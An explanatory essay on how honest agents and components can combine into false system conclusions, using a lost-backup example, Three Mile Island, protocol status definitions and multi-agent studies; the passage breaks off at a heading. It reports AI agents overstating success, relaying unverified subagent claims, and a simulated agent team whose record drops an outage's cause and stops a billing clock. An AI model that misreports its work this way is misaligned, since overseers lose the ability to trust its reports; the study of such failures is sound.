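# Attributing harm when honest agents feed a system that draws false conclusions

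## How can a system say something false when none of its parts lied?

People often learn how a complicated piece of work went from a final report. When several people, programs or AI models contributed to the work, that report can be false even though every contributor reported what it believed, and readers may act on it. The problem is older than AI, but it matters more now that companies give long tasks to AI agents, which are large language models (LLMs) that act through software tools, often in teams. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* that the people who supervise such agents cannot easily retrace each step, so they depend on the agents' own reports when deciding whether to accept a result or intervene.

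### A backup that lost 60 records

A company wants to copy 1,000 customer records from an old server to an outside storage service and then delete the originals. Three AI agents handle the copying. Agent A sends the service one copy request per record. The service accepts all 1,000 requests, and A writes "done". Agent B opens the error log, finds it empty and writes "no errors". Agent C reads both notes and tells the operator, the employee in charge of the server, that all records are backed up. The operator deletes the originals.

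However, accepting a request only put it in a queue. The service then wrote 940 of the records and failed on the other 60. Failures take an hour to reach the error log, so B had checked it too early. By the time the failures appeared, the originals were gone and 60 records had no copy anywhere.

The three agents, the storage service and the error log are all components of this system, which means they are parts that report or act. A component can be a person, a program, a sensor or an AI model, and the outcome here would be the same if a human clerk replaced C. The system is a pipeline because its components pass results to one another before anything reaches the operator. A handoff occurs each time one component passes a result to the next.

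The error arose in the handoffs to C. A used "done" to mean that the service had accepted every request, but C took it to mean that the copies existed. What a word like "done" means to the component that issues it and to the one that reads it are its status semantics. An interface contract, a written or assumed agreement about what a component's output guarantees to its reader, could have given "done" a single meaning.

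A's note is quite realistic, because web servers have a standard reply, "202 Accepted", for work that they have queued. According to the reference page *202 Accepted*, this reply means that the server has received the request but has not finished processing it and does not commit to finishing. Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022) call the reply "intentionally non-committal" in *HTTP Semantics*, the specification behind ordinary web traffic. An agent that has collected 1,000 of these replies has finished sending, but the backup may have barely begun.

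C's behaviour also has a real counterpart. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A subagent is an agent that does work delegated by another agent.

### False, dishonest and misleading statements

Whether A's report was true depends on what A's job was. A had to submit the requests, and it had submitted them, so "done" was true. If its job had been to get the records safely copied, "done" would have been false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) applies that stricter test to AI programming agents, comparing what an agent delivered with the objective. In one case an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had uploaded them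 to a different place from the one the requested code change drew on. The study counts this report as overstating success. B's note was also true, because it matched the log when B looked and B's job went no further than the log.

A component is honest if it reports what it believes, and accurate if what it reports is true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the same distinction but calls accuracy "truthfulness", and notes that an agent with limited knowledge can always be honest but cannot always be truthful. A and B were honest and accurate. C was honest but inaccurate, because it reported its false belief that every record had a copy.

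A dishonest report contradicts what its author believes, but it may still be true. Marsili writes in *Lying and Insincerity* that sincerity is "measured against the mind, not against the world". If C had believed that some copies were missing but announced a complete backup on a night when all 1,000 happened to succeed, C would have been dishonest but accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. Philosophers dispute whether that intention is necessary, and Marsili reports growing agreement that a lie need not aim to deceive. C did not lie on either view, because both require the speaker to disbelieve the statement.

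Belief comes in degrees, which complicates this a little. Under Marsili's criterion, a speaker is insincere when they are more confident that the statement is false than that it is true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* similarly treats an answer as honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. Suppose C thought the backup was 70% likely to be complete. Its unqualified assurance that the backup was complete would pass both tests, but an operator about to delete the originals would want to know about the 30% chance that it wasn't.

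Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, argue that such a definition leaves out too much. They hold that an act is honest to the extent that it gives the other party objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate. A speaker must be as informative as the exchange requires and must avoid claims that the listener would not want to rely on, given the stakes and the speaker's evidence. In their example, a weather report leads Norma to believe that it will stay dry. She can tell that to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, but she should not assert it without qualification to someone planning a hike that rain would make dangerous.

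If C knew that the operator meant to delete the originals, it was in Norma's position, because two short notes were weak grounds for an unqualified assurance. If C had doubts and withheld them, Nejati-Mehr and colleagues could call that dishonest. If it never considered the stakes, it fell short of full honesty and misled through negligence. Their account captures something the operator had every right to expect. The thin definition is more useful for tracing an accident, though, because it separates what C believed from how carefully C formed that belief and passed it on, and training C never to contradict its beliefs would not have saved the 60 records.

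A statement is misleading if it invites its reader to draw a false conclusion, whether or not the statement itself is true. Intention is not part of this definition, though it often features in everyday accusations. Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, sets deliberate misleading, in which a speaker uses a truth to produce a false belief, beside several careless or innocent ways of spreading falsehood. The backup has room for most of them:

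- B's true note was a case of negligent misleading if B should have known about the delay in the log.
- C's message was a negligent falsehood if C should have checked before making the claim.
- Had B written that the log was empty but ran an hour behind, and had C dropped the second half, B would have taken due care and C would have misused its words.

How much care a speaker owes depends partly on the speaker's role. In Saul's example, a public health official who repeats an unchecked rumour at a press conference is negligent, while a bartender who repeats it to a friend may not be.

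Some researchers who study AI agents also leave out intention when they judge whether a report is misleading. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review sets of files. They call a report on an incomplete review misleading if it claims full coverage or doesn't disclose the gap, and they don't infer why the agent wrote it.

### When every sentence is true

The loss did not depend on C's false sentence. Suppose C forwards the two notes unchanged. The operator reads "done, no errors", wrongly concludes that every record has a copy, and deletes the originals. The same 60 records disappear, but no component has written anything false.

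| Statement | Did its author believe it? | Was it true? | False conclusion it invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "done" | Yes | Yes, the service had accepted all 1,000 requests | The copies exist |
| B: "no errors" | Yes | Yes, the log was empty when B read it | No copy has failed |
| C: all records are backed up | Yes | No, 60 had no copy | Deleting the originals is safe |
| C in the variant: "done, no errors" | Yes | Yes, in the senses that A and B intended | All records have copies |

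Both versions are cases of system-level misrepresentation, in which a system's output states or invites a false conclusion although no component reported anything it disbelieved. The output states the falsehood in the first version and only invites it in the variant. Philosophers know the variant's pattern from other settings. *Negligent Falsehood, White Ignorance, and False News*, a chapter largely about communities and their news, centres on cases in which "a collection of true utterances may together convey a falsehood". Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* raises the same possibility for companies of truthful AI agents.

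A case falls outside the definition if any agent knowingly says something false. If B had seen 60 failures in the log and still written "no errors", B would have lied, and the pipeline would only have passed the lie on to the operator. The word "invites" also needs a limit, because a hasty reader can draw a false conclusion from almost anything. If an operator reads "requests accepted, copies pending" and deletes the originals, the mistake is the operator's own. A reasonable test is whether a competent person in the operator's position, with only the information the pipeline supplied, would have drawn the same conclusion. A competent operator who read "Done, no errors" at the end of a backup job would probably conclude that the backup had succeeded.

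### What it means for an AI model to believe something

All of this takes for granted that C believed what it wrote. With a human clerk nobody would question that. A sensor or a simple script has no beliefs to contradict, so it cannot be dishonest in this sense. AI models are the difficult case, and researchers have adopted a working substitute for belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, acknowledge the continuing debate over whether models believe anything in the human sense. They treat as a model's belief the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that the answer fits its answers to related questions. (They also use "accuracy" for a match between that belief and the facts. For a component that reports what it believes, this comes to the same thing as a match between report and facts.)

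An investigator could try this on C by showing it the two notes again, with no operator waiting for good news, and asking several times whether all 1,000 records have copies, then asking a related question, such as whether deleting the originals would lose any data. C's message to the operator was honest if it consistently answers that the copies exist and deletion is safe, and dishonest if it consistently answers that some copies are missing. If its answers keep changing, C has no settled belief, and Ren and colleagues would not count the message as a lie.

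A model is honest in this sense if what it tells its user agrees with what it reports consistently without pressure. This is a modest claim that requires no view about consciousness or good character, but it has weaknesses. Xiao and colleagues warn that an answer given later may reflect a judgment that the model has since revised. In some cases researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model takes to be true, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that honesty then has no working definition.

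### Four questions inside "who is responsible?"

Once the loss is discovered, someone at the company will ask who is responsible. The word has several senses, and people switch between them without noticing. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, credits the philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Joel Feinberg with showing how often earlier writers had misunderstood one another, and sometimes confused themselves, by mixing those senses. Vincent, in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes six concepts and uses them to identify common sources of dispute. Four questions cover most of what people want to know about responsibility for the lost records.

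**What caused the harm?** Causal responsibility is the extent to which an outcome depended on what a component did. The company would have lost nothing if the 60 writes had succeeded, or if the deletion had not happened. If A had written "accepted" instead of "done", C might have waited. B might have seen the failures in time if the log had been faster. The log and the storage service count as causes as much as any person does. Whether anyone can calculate each one's share is a separate problem.

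**Who could have known?** The relevant facts were in different places. A had seen that the service only accepted the requests. The log's maintainers presumably knew about the delay. C had neither fact, but C or the operator could have asked the storage service for a count of the stored records.

**Who deserves blame?** Blame is responsibility adjusted for what a component or person knew or should have known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives two conditions that philosophers usually set for moral responsibility, control over the action and adequate knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three: a causal connection to the outcome, the ability to consider the consequences and the freedom to act otherwise. The operator had control, since nobody forced the deletion,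 but may have had no reason to doubt C. Whoever connected B to a log without finding out how quickly failures reach it has a weaker excuse. A person can also be able to find something out without having a duty to. An engineer in another department could perhaps have discovered the delay, but nobody would blame that engineer for not looking. Gardner adds that a person can be answerable for an action, meaning they have to explain it, and have a perfectly good explanation. The operator must give the company an account of the deletion whether or not the operator is to blame.

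Liability is legal responsibility for harm, and it can fall on someone who did nothing blameworthy. If the company promised its customers that it would keep their records safe, it may owe them compensation even though every employee acted sensibly. C wrote the message that prompted the deletion, but C owns nothing, so it cannot compensate anyone.

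## How do true status reports come to be misread?

In 1979 the operators of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, believed for more than two hours that an open valve was shut. Their main evidence was a light on the control panel. The light was working, but it indicated only that the plant had sent the valve a signal to close, much as A's "done" meant only that the storage service had accepted every request.

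### The valve light at Three Mile Island

Shortly after 4:00 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The water cooling the reactor heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed. The reactor shut down automatically eight seconds after the first pump stopped. Five seconds later the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open. A light on the panel showed that the electric power used to open the valve was off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut.

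It stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes about 32,000 gallons of cooling water, over a third of the system's capacity, escaped through the valve and through a drainage line that the operators had opened. Other evidence pointed to a leak throughout:

| Time | Evidence of a leak | How the operators read it |
|---|---|---|
| From 4:01 | The water level rose in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor, while pressure in the system fell | The system had plenty of water |
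| 4:11 | An alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building | One operator did not know where the water came from and recommended switching off the sump pumps |
| 4:20 | Instruments counted more neutrons than normal in the core, a sign of steam bubbles | They did not recognise the sign |
| After 5:00 | The main coolant pumps shook severely, because they were pumping steam as well as water | The shaking might damage the pumps, so they switched them off |
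| First two hours | The drain pipe below the valve reached 285°F | The pipe was still cooling after the valve's brief opening |

The hot pipe should have been enough to show that the valve was open, since one emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign of this. But the pipe had run hot for weeks, which the operators attributed to a slightly leaking valve, so they were used to high readings. They did not close a backup valve until 6:22. The plant had added the light about a year earlier, after the same valve stuck open in an earlier incident, but the light did not show whether the valve had closed.

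The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979) agreed with other investigators that the accident would have stayed minor if the operators had kept the emergency cooling running. It denied that "operator error" was the fundamental cause, and pointed to deficient training, confusing procedures and an engineer's warning that never reached the operators. The commission found that the indicator light "showed only that the signal had been sent", and that the operators relied on it and did not heed other indications. They also faced over 100 alarms and could not suppress the unimportant ones.

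### A test for handoffs

A reader can safely draw a conclusion from a status only if what the status guarantees implies that conclusion. Anyone can test this by looking for a situation in which the guarantee is met but the conclusion is false. The valve light guaranteed that the plant had sent the signal to close, and its reader concluded that the valve was closed. If the valve sticks open, the signal has been sent but the valve is not closed.

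"Every situation" is too strict if taken literally, because hardly any status report could rule out every conceivable fault. Readers therefore rely on background assumptions. If k stands for those assumptions, the test is whether p and k together imply q. At Three Mile Island, k was "the valve obeys the signal". Writing k down lets other people check it. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at plants with reactors from the same manufacturer, which had not told its customers.

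An unstated k also helps a misreading persist. Whenever the valve worked, the light matched the valve's position, so nothing showed the operators that the light indicated something else.

In a pipeline the reader at one handoff becomes the producer at the next, so the user's conclusion depends on every implication along the way. The backup had three handoffs that mattered:

| Handoff | What the producer had grounds to guarantee (p) | What the reader concluded (q) | Does p imply q? |
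|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | The service has accepted 1,000 requests | 1,000 copies exist | No, a queued copy can fail |
| B to C | The log was empty when B read it | No copy has failed | No, the log runs an hour late |
| C to operator | Nothing beyond the two notes | Deleting the originals is safe | No |

The last row is easy to get wrong. If an investigator takes C's sentence at face value, p becomes "all records are backed up", which does imply that deletion is safe. The final handoff then looks sound, although it came immediately before the loss. To find the fault, the investigator has to ask what C had grounds to guarantee and trace those grounds back to A and B.

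C also had two reports that seemed to support each other. Neither was about how many records were in storage, so their agreement added very little evidence about that number.

A failed implication leaves the conclusion unsupported but not necessarily false. If all 1,000 writes had succeeded, the same three messages would have led the operator to a true conclusion, and nobody would have noticed the weakness. Longer chains are more likely to contain a failed implication. If each of 20 handoffs is sound 99% of the time and they fail independently, all 20 are sound only about 82% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because real handoffs rarely fail independently. Several readers can draw false conclusions from the same slow log, for example.

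Engineers who run cloud services regularly see true reports misread. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Lecture 5 Failures* describes a class of failures that typically occur because "upstream and downstream services" interpret things differently, and notes that the root cause isn't limited to any one system. An engineer who tests each service separately could therefore find nothing wrong with any of them.

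### Five mismatches

There are at least five ways for p to fall short of q, and a single handoff can suffer from several of them.

The operators mistook a command for its effect when they read the valve light, and the web reply "202 Accepted" can be misread in the same way. Under the specification by Fielding and colleagues, the server may still disallow an accepted request when it processes it. HTTP, the protocol behind ordinary web traffic, also has no way to send a second status once the work has finished or failed, so the sender has to check back. An older version of the specification, quoted in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2015), recommended a 202 reply when a deletion "will likely succeed but has not yet been enacted". A program that treats this reply as confirmation will report that a file has been deleted while it is still there.

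Readers can mistake a true report about one part of a system for a report about the whole. The pressurizer gauge at Three Mile Island measured the water in one tank. As steam formed in the reactor, it pushed water into that tank, so the gauge rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators concluded that the whole system was nearly full and cut the emergency water injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Kemeny Commission found that without that cut, the core would have escaped damage even with a relief valve stuck open.

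A milder case occurs in software that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which AI models use outside tools and data. MCP lets a server deliver a long list one page at a time, with a field called "nextCursor" to indicate that more results may follow. A program that ignores this field gets only the first page. That page is accurate, but the model using the program may tell its user that a file on page two does not exist.

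Readers can mistake old information for current information. The printer that recorded alarms at Three Mile Island ran more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed, so anyone reading it was learning about an earlier state of the plant. An example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives a list of available tools a lifetime of five minutes. If the server changes its tools within that time, it should notify programs that have subscribed to changes, but a program without a subscription can go on using the old list. B made a similar but more serious mistake. If the whole backup took less than an hour, the log would have been empty whatever happened to the copies, so B's check could not have found a failure.

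Readers can also mistake the absence of a report for a negative finding. A blank record may mean that someone looked and found nothing, or that nobody looked. Tool results in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have an optional error flag, "isError". Under the protocol's schema, a missing flag counts as false, meaning that the call succeeded. If a tool's author forgot to set the flag, every call therefore appears to succeed. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) lists this as a type of fault, in which a server returns a success response even though the underlying tool failed.

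Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, deliberately caused 21 failures on ten live servers, for instance by requesting a tool that did not exist or supplying the wrong type of input. A reader could detect all 21 failures from the text, but the machine-readable fields revealed only 18. In the other three, the fields were those of a success, so a program that checked only the fields would have carried on.

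Language models that read the text can also misread it. Mehan gave the same failures to two small models, sometimes with added guidance. Llama 3.2 never mistook a failure for a success, but a much smaller Qwen model did so in 11 of 420 trials. Larger models may well do better. The sample is too small to show how common such results are. For safety, Mehan also avoided timeouts and half-finished writes, the failures most like the lost backup.

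The remaining mismatch arises when someone treats a tentative claim as settled. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can label a tool as read-only, meaning that the tool changes nothing. Under the MCP schema, such labels are "hints" that are not guaranteed to describe the tool faithfully, and programs should not rely on them when the server is untrusted. A developer who lets an agent run every "read-only" tool without asking the user is treating the hint as a guarantee. A tentative finding can also be taken as settled when one AI agent summarises another's findings and leaves out the qualifications.

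If a server does not specify whether a tool can destroy data, the schema's default is that it can, so a program treats the tool as risky before calling it. But if the server does not specify whether the call failed, the default is that it succeeded, so the program proceeds as if the call had worked.

### What current status definitions leave open

Published standards could settle many of these questions by defining their terms. Besides HTTP and MCP, two standards matter for AI agents. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different companies pass tasks to one another, and Google Cloud's *REST Resource* documents the states a task can be in. OpenTelemetry is a widely used standard for recording what software does. Its *Tracing API* calls the record of a single operation a "span" and gives each span a status.

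| Status | Definition | What the reader still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP: 202 Accepted | "accepted for processing, but the processing has not been completed" | Whether the work ever happened |
| A2A: submitted | "successfully submitted and acknowledged" | Whether the agent has started |
| A2A: completed | "finished successfully" | What the agent counted as success |
| MCP: no error flag | "assumed to be false (the call was successful)" | Whether anything checked for an error |
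| OpenTelemetry: Unset | "The default status" | Whether the operation succeeded |
| OpenTelemetry: Ok | "validated by an Application developer or Operator to have completed successfully" | What the validation covered |
| OpenTelemetry: Error | "The operation contains an error" | Whether the operation had any effect before it failed |

Of the four, HTTP is the most explicit about what its status does not guarantee. But a precise definition protects the reader only if somebody passes it on. A condensed 1,000 carefully defined replies into "done", so HTTP's definition did not save the 60 records.

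The meaning of the A2A "completed" state depends on the task. If the operator's software had asked A to submit 1,000 copy requests, A could truthfully mark the task as completed as soon as the queue accepted the last one. Google's documentation is inconsistent, since another Google Cloud page defines the state as "finished" and omits "successfully". Both pages have a separate state for failure, so a reader could reasonably infer success from either. Neither definition specifies who judges success or by what standard.

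An agent's status report may be hard to check from outside. The early A2A specification from 2025 describes agents as "potentially opaque" and is meant to let them cooperate without access to each other's internal state. That is sensible for companies that want to keep their systems private, but it makes the delegating agent depend heavily on the status it gets back. Completion is also final. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a request to subscribe to updates on a completed task returns an error. If copies fail an hour after A marks its task as completed, C cannot learn of it by subscribing to that task, and somebody has to start a new enquiry.

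A reply in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can indicate success at one layer and failure at another. In one example from the MCP documentation, a tool rejects a departure date because it is in the past, and the result has the type "complete" and an error flag set to true. MCP's *Errors* calls this kind of reply "a successful JSON-RPC result", JSON-RPC being the message format that carries the call. The message arrived and the exchange is over, but the tool did not do what the model wanted. A monitoring program that records only delivery and completion would count the call as a success. Even an explicit "no error" may not mean the task was done, because a tool that places a copy request in a queue has run without error whether or not the copy is made.

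Other MCP errors, such as a request for an unknown tool, are sent outside the result. *Errors* says "the model never sees" them, although the 2026 specification allows programs to show them to the model. An agent cannot mention an error that its software withholds, so its report may omit the error and still be honest.

OpenTelemetry distinguishes an absence of errors from a confirmed success, which B's note did not do. However, the standard advises software libraries to leave the status as "Unset" unless there is an error, and generally not to set "Ok" themselves, so most spans will never carry the confirmation. A routine success therefore looks the same as an operation that nobody examined, and an engineer who assumes that every operation succeeded because the screen shows no errors repeats B's mistake.

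When a developer sets an operation's status to "Ok", OpenTelemetry treats that status as final and advises analysis tools to suppress errors they would otherwise raise. This is reasonable, since developers often want to silence expected errors such as a missing web page. But if a developer sets "Ok" when a queue accepts a request, the status can hide a later error in the same operation.

The standard also lets a span end while the spans beneath it are still running, and ending it has no effect on them. The span for sending work to a queue may end before the span for processing that work has started. So A's part of the record could have closed without an error before the storage service had written any customer records.

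### When the monitor and the users see different things

In many systems, no one reads the status reports most of the time. A monitoring program checks each component and switches to a spare when one fails. This works well when a component stops completely, but many faults are subtler. Peng Huang and six colleagues called these "gray failures" in 2017. *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019) gives examples from their paper, including random loss of network data, degraded performance, and unreliable file reads and writes.

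In *Gray Failure*, a talk on experience at Microsoft's cloud service, Li and Huang (2024) attribute most major availability breakdowns to faults of this kind. They identify "differential observability" as a key feature, meaning that the system's failure detectors may miss a problem that already affects the software depending on the system. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) gives a simple example in which probes inside a data centre find a service working well, while an overwhelmed firewall has kept its users out for an hour. Each probe's result is true, but it shows only that the service answers requests from inside the building, and its reader wrongly concludes that customers can use the service.

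Suppose the backup's storage service had a health monitor that submitted a test request every minute. It would have received "202 Accepted" each time and displayed a green light, while 6% of the writes failed. The service's spare equipment would have stayed idle because the monitor had detected no failures. A second monitor of the same design would have added no information. To detect the failures, engineers would have needed a probe that did what a customer does, such as storing a record and then reading it back.

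When users experience a fault that the monitor doesn't detect, it is also harder to say who could have known about it. The service's engineers could cite a monitor that was working as designed. The customers whose records had vanished had better evidence of the fault, but they couldn't explain it because they had no access to the system.

### Stating the guarantee in a contract

In design by contract, which the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer developed in the 1980s, programmers write guarantees into the program itself. A precondition is what must be true before a piece of code runs, and a postcondition is what the code guarantees when it finishes. If one component relies on another's result, its precondition should follow from the other's postcondition. This is the implication test again, with p and q written down so that a programmer or a program can compare them.

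A's postcondition was that the service had accepted a request for every record. The precondition for deleting the originals should have been that the service held a readable copy of every record. The difference is plain when the two are written side by side, but nobody had written down either one for the backup, and the word "done" hid the difference.

Written conditions matter most when engineers move a component into a new system. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, destroyed itself less than a minute into its flight. Its builders had reused navigation software from Ariane 4. It converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. The value stayed within that limit on Ariane 4's flight path, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, so the conversion failed and the navigation unit shut down.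 The backup unit ran the same software and had failed the same way a moment earlier.

The failed unit sent diagnostic data to the rocket's main computer. The data were a genuine sign of failure, but the computer's software treated them as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles hard to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The reused software had met its guarantee on Ariane 4 because a background assumption, the k of the implication test, was true there. The assumption no longer held on Ariane 5, although nobody had changed the code. With a precondition stating the limit, the engineers could have compared it with the new flight path, but somebody would still have had to make the comparison.

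*Outcome Monitors* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents' tools. When a monitor detects that a tool's result violates a condition, the agent receives the original result and an "outcome contract", a receipt that states the expected and observed results. Such a receipt could have shown C that the service held 940 of the 1,000 copies requested, provided that someone had made the number of stored copies a condition and the monitor had counted them after the queue emptied.

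## What happens when well-behaved AI agents are combined?

The backup team had only three agents, each of which wrote one note. In larger teams, agents may read and rewrite one another's summaries for many rounds, or several agents may judge the same proposal while a program counts their votes. Such teams sometimes catch mistakes that a single agent would miss, as designers often expect, but repeated summarizing and voting can each also turn honest contributions into a false conclusion.

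Agents that behave well alone do not necessarily behave well in teams. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks, ten in consulting and two in software, in which business goals conflicted with safety guidelines. The teams achieved better business results but followed the guidelines less closely. The study did not measure whether the teams' reports were true.

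### A company record that lost its cause

Rohit Krishnan, who writes Strange Loop Canon, built a simulated company, Helios Field Services, to test whether truthful agents could produce a misleading organisation. The company had dispatch tickets, email, chat messages, billing records and a running clock. Five AI agents ran it: an operations lead, a finance controller, a customer lead, an engineering lead and a risk and compliance officer. Each could see and change different parts of the company's systems.

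An important customer, Clearwater Medical, suffered an outage, and the agents had to work out what had happened and deal with it. Evidence arrived in rounds. The cause was a decision to hold back an approval, and it dropped out of the company's record step by step:

- The finance controller wrote a line that mentioned "release timing" but not the decision to hold.
- The engineering lead read that line and wrote about the order of releases, with no trace of the hold.
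- The operations lead read the engineering line, moved the work order to "monitoring" and added a note about a handoff.

By round 6 the record contained a settled account that left out the cause. It also contained a plainly false entry. Helios had a service-level agreement, a contract that promised the customer a certain standard of service, and a clock in the billing system tracked how long the outage had lasted. The outage lasted long enough that Helios should have opened a credit and a review, but the billing system's clock ended up stopped, so an auditor who consulted the system would have got the wrong answer.

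The agents could have corrected this in about round 5, when the decisive evidence became visible to all five, but they kept to their earlier accounts in five more write-ups. Pressure from the company's leadership seemed to make no difference, since the same thing happened without it. Krishnan also noticed that the agents' stated reasons contradicted the official entries they had changed, which leaves some doubt about whether every agent was honest.

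Krishnan then gave the same scenario, with the same random seeds, to a single agent, and its record did not drift. Krishnan concludes that the agents were well behaved individually and that the failure came from combining them. Krishnan speculates that this happened because agents prefer their own narratives and do not go beyond the job descriptions in their prompts. The control supports the conclusion better than this explanation, because replacing five agents with one removes the handoffs and the job boundaries, and presumably also brings together evidence that had been divided among the five. Any of these changes could have prevented the drift.

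Krishnan describes only one scenario in detail and gives no failure rate. Krishnan set aside several earlier scenarios that did not produce the effect. The agents stayed cautious when a scenario looked like a test of whether they would lie about a cause. In another scenario, the serious evidence was so visible that the team kept the correct severity rating. Searching for a scenario this way can show that a failure is possible, but not that it is common.

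Some of the discarded scenarios showed the agents raw evidence too early or told them to revise stale explanations. Others gave every role the same lasting memo, and the company then behaved "like a group editing one note". So the drift seems to have depended on agents working from one another's summaries at the start. Once they had committed to a story, seeing the evidence was not enough to change it.

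*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for that last observation. It studied six widely used frameworks for building agent teams and found that small errors could become a shared false belief as agents reused one another's messages. The paper calls the resulting resistance to correction "consensus inertia".

### Doubt that disappears at a handoff

The Helios agents lost a fact, but a chain of agents can also pass on a fact and lose an agent's doubts about it. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it "confidence laundering" when an agent makes an uncertain decision and hands it over in a tidy form that invites too much trust. A complete database command looks ready to run and a fluent answer looks well reasoned, however unsure the agent was when it produced them.

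In their example, an agent has to choose one of three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The agent sends the most probable query, which is the same in both cases, so the next component receives identical text. Any calculation based on that text alone must give the same result for the near-certainty and the near-tie. Similarly, C would have sent the operator the same sentence about the backup whether it was 70% or 99% confident.

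To measure how much doubt a reader can recover, Shi and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen-1.5B, answer questions by searching the web. The model answered each question 20 times. They grouped answers with the same meaning and labelled the model uncertain about a question if its answers were widely scattered. A second component then had to predict the label from what the first one handed over. They tried four kinds of handoff:

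| What the next component received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.618 | 0.703 |
| The answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| The answer and a description of the doubt in words | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| The answer and data from the model's internal state | 0.874 | 0.893 |

AUROC is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen uncertain case above a randomly chosen confident one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The bare answer was only slightly better than guessing. A verbal description recovered much of the missing information, and internal data recovered more, but an agent can pass on internal data only if the next component can read it.

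The accuracy column is less impressive than it looks, because the model was uncertain about roughly 79% of the questions under the paper's strict threshold. If the predictors faced the same mix, one that always answered "uncertain" would have matched the accuracy of the verbal description.

A reader could not have inferred the model's uncertainty from the difficulty of a question, because the model was highly uncertain about 78% of questions labelled easy and 77% of those labelled hard. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose a small model that is often uncertain, and a stronger model might have less uncertainty to lose. The table also shows only whether the next component could detect uncertainty, not whether it would then check the answer or ask for help.

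Ordinary summaries can likewise drop the fact that nobody ever verified a claim, as Hu found in *Silence Is Endorsement*.

### One misinformed agent in a debate

Agents in a team often work from different documents, some of which are wrong. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when nobody intends to deceive but some agents have read a false passage. With a language model's help, they wrote 10,278 such passages covering 1,142 questions about common sense, general knowledge and morality, and tried them on three openly available models.

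A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 0.12 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means every answer is right. Irrelevant passages and meaningless filler usually lowered it by at most 0.06. A plain false statement lowered accuracy about as much as one written as a rumour or as propaganda.

Becker and colleagues then gave the false passage to none, one, two or all of three agents and had them debate each question for up to five turns. When two of the three agents are well informed, a debate will often reach the right answer, but that may only be because the two outnumber the third. To separate the effect of debate from the effect of numbers, the researchers also gave the false passage to the same number of agents in groups of three that never communicated, and took the majority answer.

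With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than this silent vote. On the moral questions it was worse for all three models, by 0.07 to 0.12 when the debaters decided by voting. The two informed agents would have outvoted the misinformed one, but it sometimes persuaded one of them during the debate. When most or all of the agents were misinformed, debate often helped, by up to 0.24 when the debaters decided by voting. Three misinformed agents still scored 0.16 to 0.45 lower after debating than a single agent that had read nothing false.

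Misinformed agents had more opportunities to change their peers' minds because they disagreed with them far more often, in 50–93% of pairs compared with 7–39% for informed agents. When an informed agent disagreed with a misinformed one, it switched to the false answer no more often than it switched to the answer of any other agent it disagreed with.

Speaking order also mattered. Other agents adopted a misinformed agent's answer in 24–62% of cases when that agent spoke last and in at most 17% when it spoke first. In one version of the debate, the last speaker's answer became the group's answer. C had a similar position in the backup pipeline because the operator heard only from C.

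Adding one sentence to the prompt, warning that the extra information might be unreliable, recovered up to 0.18 in accuracy under voting when all three agents were misinformed. The warning did not measurably reduce accuracy when the information was true. Adding a fourth agent to list unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy, possibly because the other agents had already stated their answers.

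These figures probably overstate the everyday danger. For the debates, Becker and colleagues kept only passages that two AI judges had confirmed as pointing to the wrong answer. On the two question types with only two possible answers, those passages reduced accuracy three to seven times as much as the passages they excluded.

### When honest agents do recover the facts

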